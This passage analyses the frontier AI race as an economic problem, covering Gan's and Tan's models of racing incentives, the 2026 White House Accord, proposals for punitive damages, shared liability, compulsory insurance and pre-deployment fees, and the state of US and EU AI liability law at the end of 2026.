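The economist Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from companies ignoring the danger they create for each other in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between an AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months. A common rule holding them all to the speed that is best for them as a group would lengthen it to 69 months.

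Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Capability research brings the end of the period closer. If a company slows its capability research, each new level of capability arrives after more safety research, which lowers the danger, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

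Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.25 per cent, which is the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, since the rest falls on its two rivals, so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 per cent. Competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing company won't wait a month unless doing so reduces the hazard by about 8.3 per cent.

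Gan then removed the two pressures one at a time:

| Pressures on each company | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Competes for the prize and ignores the danger to rivals | 50% | 75% |
| Ignores the danger to rivals only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Competes for the prize only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total reduction. But if companies first start counting all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for about 65 per cent. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every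 benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger as a company that counts all of it.

The figures also depend on how dangerous the race is. When Gan set the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest's share was 69 per cent if the contest was removed first and 20 per cent if it was removed second. The average was 44 per cent, so ignoring the danger to rivals accounted for slightly more than the contest did.

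Gan took two of his assumptions, the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest looks powerful partly because he used it to explain whatever speed the other pressures could not.

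Gan calls the numbers a scenario rather than an estimate. His method fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because the other pressures alone would then make companies race faster than he assumed. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those do not assume a full-speed race. The method also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months.

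Companies move much faster when they race than under a common rule, and this result depends least on these choices. The figure of 69 months is less useful because it comes from a rule under which capability research almost stops. If the rule could delay the companies by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

One company acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. This is consistent with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' view that restraint can spread, but here the effect is too weak to replace a rule.

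Gan's model also leaves out harm to people outside the industry. Each company counts only its own possible losses, and even the common rule includes only the losses of the three companies. His results therefore compare the contest with the harm that companies do to one another, not with limited liability as a whole. A government that counted deaths and damage elsewhere might want a slower pace than the common rule sets, unless it thought the benefits to customers justified more speed.

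### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Each also agreed to have an internal team check that these controls work, to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though it says that turning these steps into law may make sense.

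Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not cover how fast companies may develop. Each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead, and making the four steps compulsory would not change that incentive. Companies would not keep a voluntary promise to go slower either, since each would gain by breaking it.

The accord could still make the race safer by leading companies to do more safety research. When Gan raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent at every company, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent. Part of the benefit disappeared because the companies responded by raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing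 would cancel between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

The fall of 21 percentage points depends on an increase in safety spending that Gan assumed and the voluntary accord doesn't require. He also could not judge how well the audits would work. His model leaves out the possibility that an auditor might find a serious fault and the board might delay a release because of it. The accord therefore seems more likely to prevent particular mistakes than to change the incentive to hurry.

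### Does the winner take everything?

The case for racing is strongest when coming second is worth nothing. In the simplified version of Tan's model, going first is worth 90 if the follower gets nothing and 36 if the follower gets 60. If waiting lowers the danger from 10 to 9 per cent, a company will wait once it stands to lose about 3,540 when the follower gets 60, compared with 9,000 when the follower gets nothing.

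Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the first AGI would speed up research in every field and give its owner overwhelming economic and military power. Gan assumes the leader has a much smaller advantage. In his main case, a company a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. Neither figure comes from observing a real market.

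The market does not currently look winner-takes-all, and a company that falls behind can still be worth a great deal. Investors value both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars, and the swings in OpenAI's sales from one model to the next suggest that customers can switch.

If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might become permanent. No company has yet made its lead permanent in this way, so this is a forecast. But companies act on what they expect, so one that believes the winner will take everything has the same reason to race whether or not it is right.

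Tan argues that companies already sacrifice safety for speed, citing the senior safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and the company's decision to disband their team. Some of these researchers said that products were taking priority over safety, but ordinary competition for customers could lead to the same complaint.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize will be just as large afterwards. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence against this, since neither company waited for its rivals to agree to stop. But the pauses that ended lasted only weeks, so the companies probably lost little of any lead they had. A company that believed second place was worthless would find it much harder to stop for a year.

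## Proposals to enlarge the losses or shrink the prize for AI developers

In the earlier example, the developer's owners would choose the cautious course over the fast one if a catastrophe cost them another 1,900, or if a large success made the firm worth less than 110 instead of 300. Most proposals for changing developers' incentives try either to increase what owners lose in a catastrophe or to reduce what they gain from a large success.

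### Damages for a disaster that nearly happened

Punitive damages are money a court makes a defendant pay on top of compensation. In 2024 Weil proposed that courts award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

Suppose a careless release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a mishap that does 10 of damage, and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that does 100,000. The catastrophe adds 10 to the average harm, but the developer could never pay for it. If courts add 1,000 to the damages for every mishap, the developer pays an extra 10 on average, which gives it reason to take the catastrophe into account. It needs assets of only 1,010 to pay for a mishap.

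*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections. The idea is new to American law and may violate the constitutional right to due process. (The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in the example they are 100 times the compensation.) Mishaps that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find. Juries' estimates of that danger would vary widely, and developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of doing more safety work.

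A rough estimate may still be better than the present practice, which in effect values the avoided catastrophe at zero. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that mishaps that reveal the risk do occur. But the proposal does nothing about a catastrophe that isn't preceded by a smaller mishap.

### Making rivals pay what a failed developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay for all the damage it causes, the rest of the industry should pay the remainder. If a developer worth 100 caused damage of 1,000, it would pay 100 and its rivals would divide the other 900. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, judged from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. American insurers already pay claims against failed competitors in a similar way, through state guaranty associations.

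The rule works by giving rivals a reason to inspect one another, agree on safety standards and share research that would make all their models safer. It doesn't directly make the developer that caused the damage more careful, because that developer still loses only 100.

Friedman argues that a developer would have no more reason to take risks if its rivals had to pay for the consequences, because they would pay nothing until it had run out of money. It would therefore lose as much as it does now. The public already bears the rest of the loss, and rivals are better placed than the public to stop a reckless developer. He also sees a case for helping some developers before they fail, such as one close to a breakthrough in safety. The rivals' money could then be a loan.

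The plan also needs competitors to cooperate, and Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley rejects any such exemption for AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Membership would also have to be compulsory, or the safest developers might leave, as the sounder banks left the Texas guaranty fund in the 1920s.

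Even the whole industry could not pay for the largest disasters. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The leading developers could together cover a loss the size of Katrina's, but the pandemic's cost is about three and a half times the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In addition, rivals would owe nothing unless a court first held the developer liable.

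### Compulsory insurance with a cap on liability

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that AI developers be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and be required to insure that liability. The proposal is based on American nuclear law. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear plant must buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every other operator contributes up to a fixed sum per reactor. Together these sources provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount.

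A cap can make a developer more careful or less careful, depending on how much it could have paid without the cap and how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of doing 10,000 of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society 50 on average. The table shows what it would save the developer, leaving aside lost customers and reputation.

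| | Developer that can pay 100 | Developer that can pay 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance and no cap | 0.5 | 10 |
| Liability capped at 1,000 and fully insured, premium reflects the risk | 5 | 5 |
| Liability capped at 1,000 and fully insured, same premium for everyone | 0 | 0 |

A premium that reflects the risk makes the small developer willing to pay ten times as much for the precaution. If everyone pays the same premium, the small developer has less reason to take care than it had without insurance. The large developer loses half its incentive even if the insurer prices the risk perfectly, because the cap is lower than what the developer could have paid.

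OpenAI and Anthropic now resemble the large developer, because each could pay several times the $20 billion that Trout thinks insurers could cover. A cap at that level would therefore reduce what their owners could lose. Requiring the same insurance without a cap would avoid this problem.

Insurers may not find out how careful a developer is. Schwarcz and Wolff argued in 2025, drawing on experience with cybersecurity, that liability and insurance can do only a limited amount to make AI safe. In earlier research on data breaches with Daniel Woods, they found that the lawyers who manage a company's response often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case the report helps someone sue. Fear of liability can therefore keep insurers and other companies from getting the information they need to prevent the next breach. Trout acknowledges that insurance has failed in similar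 ways elsewhere, such as when insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to treat safety as a box-checking exercise.

Trout responds by proposing a narrow insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks at a few major developers. Ideally, one specialised insurer would cover them all, perhaps a mutual owned by its customers. It would not have to cut prices to compete, and each developer would have a stake in the others' safety. Trout would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. The proposal answers the objection about competition better than the one about secrecy, because a developer facing a lawsuit would still have reason to avoid writing down damaging findings.

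### Charging developers before anything goes wrong

Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts, the defendants or the people who might sue. The threat of having to pay damages therefore deters nobody from risking such a catastrophe, and any deterrent has to take effect beforehand. Insurance premiums are paid in advance, but a private insurer charges only for claims it expects to pay. It would pay none after human extinction, so it has no reason to charge for that risk.

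In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, and that the government in return cover disasters no private insurer could. If a run had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the fee would be $10 billion. Trout concedes that the government could not pay out after an existential disaster, but the developer would already have paid the fee.

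The fee depends on estimates of very unlikely events, and developers know things about their models that regulators don't. Trout would therefore survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent of experts choose "1 in 1,000" when the average prediction was that 20 per cent would, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, experts who expect most others to be honest do best by being honest themselves.

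A developer would still want to lower its fee by understating the danger. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and surveying mostly people with no stake in the result. He also proposes fining collusion and rewarding people who report it.

Part of the revenue would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give 25, the project ends up with 400, of which the government adds 300. If one developer gives 100, the government adds nothing.

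Even honest experts could misjudge the risk, and if the true chance of the $10 trillion disaster were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the fee should be $100 billion. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods. He criticises nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum output, so operators could not lower them by operating more carefully. An AI fee based on computing power would have the same fault unless the experts judged each developer's precautions separately.

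### How much liability, or how much sharing?

Tan calculated how large a liability, or how evenly divided a prize, it would take to stop two companies from deploying AI too early. As before, a catastrophe has probability q and costs each company D, whichever caused it. V is the value of the whole prize and C the cost of deploying. The company that comes second receives a share s of the prize, and the company that goes first faces an extra liability L if a catastrophe happens. Going first is better than coming second if:

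V > (C + q × L) / [(1 − q) × (1 − 2s)]

For the two companies together, deployment is worthwhile only if:

V > (C + 2 × q × D) / (1 − q)

With no sharing, the two conditions match when L = 2D, because a catastrophe costs each of the two companies D. With no extra liability, they match when s = q × D / (C + 2 × q × D), which is always less than half.

Suppose q is 10 per cent, C is 10 and D is 1,000. Deployment is then worthwhile for the two companies together only if the prize is above 233.

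| Extra liability for going first | Share for coming second | Smallest prize worth racing for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11 |
| 0 | 25% | 22 |
| 0 | 47.6% | 233 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 122 |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 233 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 233 |

Giving the second company a quarter of the prize achieves little by itself, but combining half the required liability with half the required sharing is enough. Counting harm to people outside the two companies would require more liability or sharing.

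Tan accepts that no company could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability is better suited to disasters that people survive. He would require a developer to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose its deposit, even if nothing went wrong.

The deposit could be smaller than Tan's formula implies, because the formula assumes that the developer loses L only in a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance in the example. If the developer is certain to lose the money by deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 200 deters it as much as a liability of 2,000 would. But a certifier that approved an unsafe model would remove the deterrent, and Tan notes that a company expecting lasting dominance might give up the deposit.

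If the second company received half the prize, neither would gain by going first, even with a perfectly safe model. Tan would rather have too much delay than too little, since he thinks society can recover the benefits it loses by waiting. That seems too optimistic if the delay holds back treatments for people who are dying now. Money is also easier to share than the military or political power that Tan expects the winner to gain.

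### OpenAI's profit cap and the windfall clause

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI limited its investors' gains. Its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything more would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. A cap this high leaves most of the incentive to take risks. In the example of the fast course, a large success only triples the firm's value, so the cap would never take effect.

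In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Altman had told employees that May that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The main weakness of a voluntary cap, as his explanation suggests, is that a developer that limits its investors' returns has to compete for money with rivals that don't. It may need that money most when the race is closest.

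O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020 partly to avoid this problem. A developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, such as more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, about twenty times OpenAI's revenue in late 2026. Signing costs little while such profits seem unlikely, so developers might agree before anyone knows which of them will earn that much.

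Tan treats the windfall clause as a way to guarantee the second company a share, but O'Keefe and colleagues meant the money to benefit humanity generally. In Tan's model, neither company gains by going first if the winner gives half the prize to its rival. If the winner gives half to the public instead, the smallest prize worth racing for rises only from 11 to 22, because coming second is still worth nothing. The clause might do more to reassure a company that races because it fears what a rival would do with so much wealth.

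### The law at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Victims therefore depend mainly on ordinary state negligence and product liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But courts have decided few cases about rogue agents, and it is unclear how they would divide responsibility between the developer and the customer using the model. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes one early sign, a ruling that let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

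Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred businesses that develop or use AI from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously, according to the privacy group EPIC. The state's main AI safety law, SB 53, relies on transparency instead of liability, Fortune (2025) reported.

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but the final law does not. In a lawsuit, an audit that meets the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to use the system, and the state has until 2028 to write its rules.

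Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. PPC Land listed its committee deadline as 24 April 2026.

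This would remove liability for the harms that developers already have the least reason to prevent. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill with similar thresholds, would instead make developers liable for such disasters even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. It would also void contracts that pass the cost on to their customers. If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The bill would make cases easier to win, but an insolvent developer with no solvent partner still could not pay.

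Several federal proposals would also extend liability:

- The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI systems, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would allow both negligence and strict liability claims, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains.
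- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally as well as civilly liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

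The last of these bills could punish executives whom the others would not. An executive's prison sentence, unlike the damages a company can pay, is not limited by the company's assets.

Other federal bills could override some state laws. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also displace state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Its effect on liability would depend partly on whether it also displaced ordinary injury suits. In the House, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their priorities include company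 liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). A new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The European Union has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, property damage and lost data without proving negligence, but they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.
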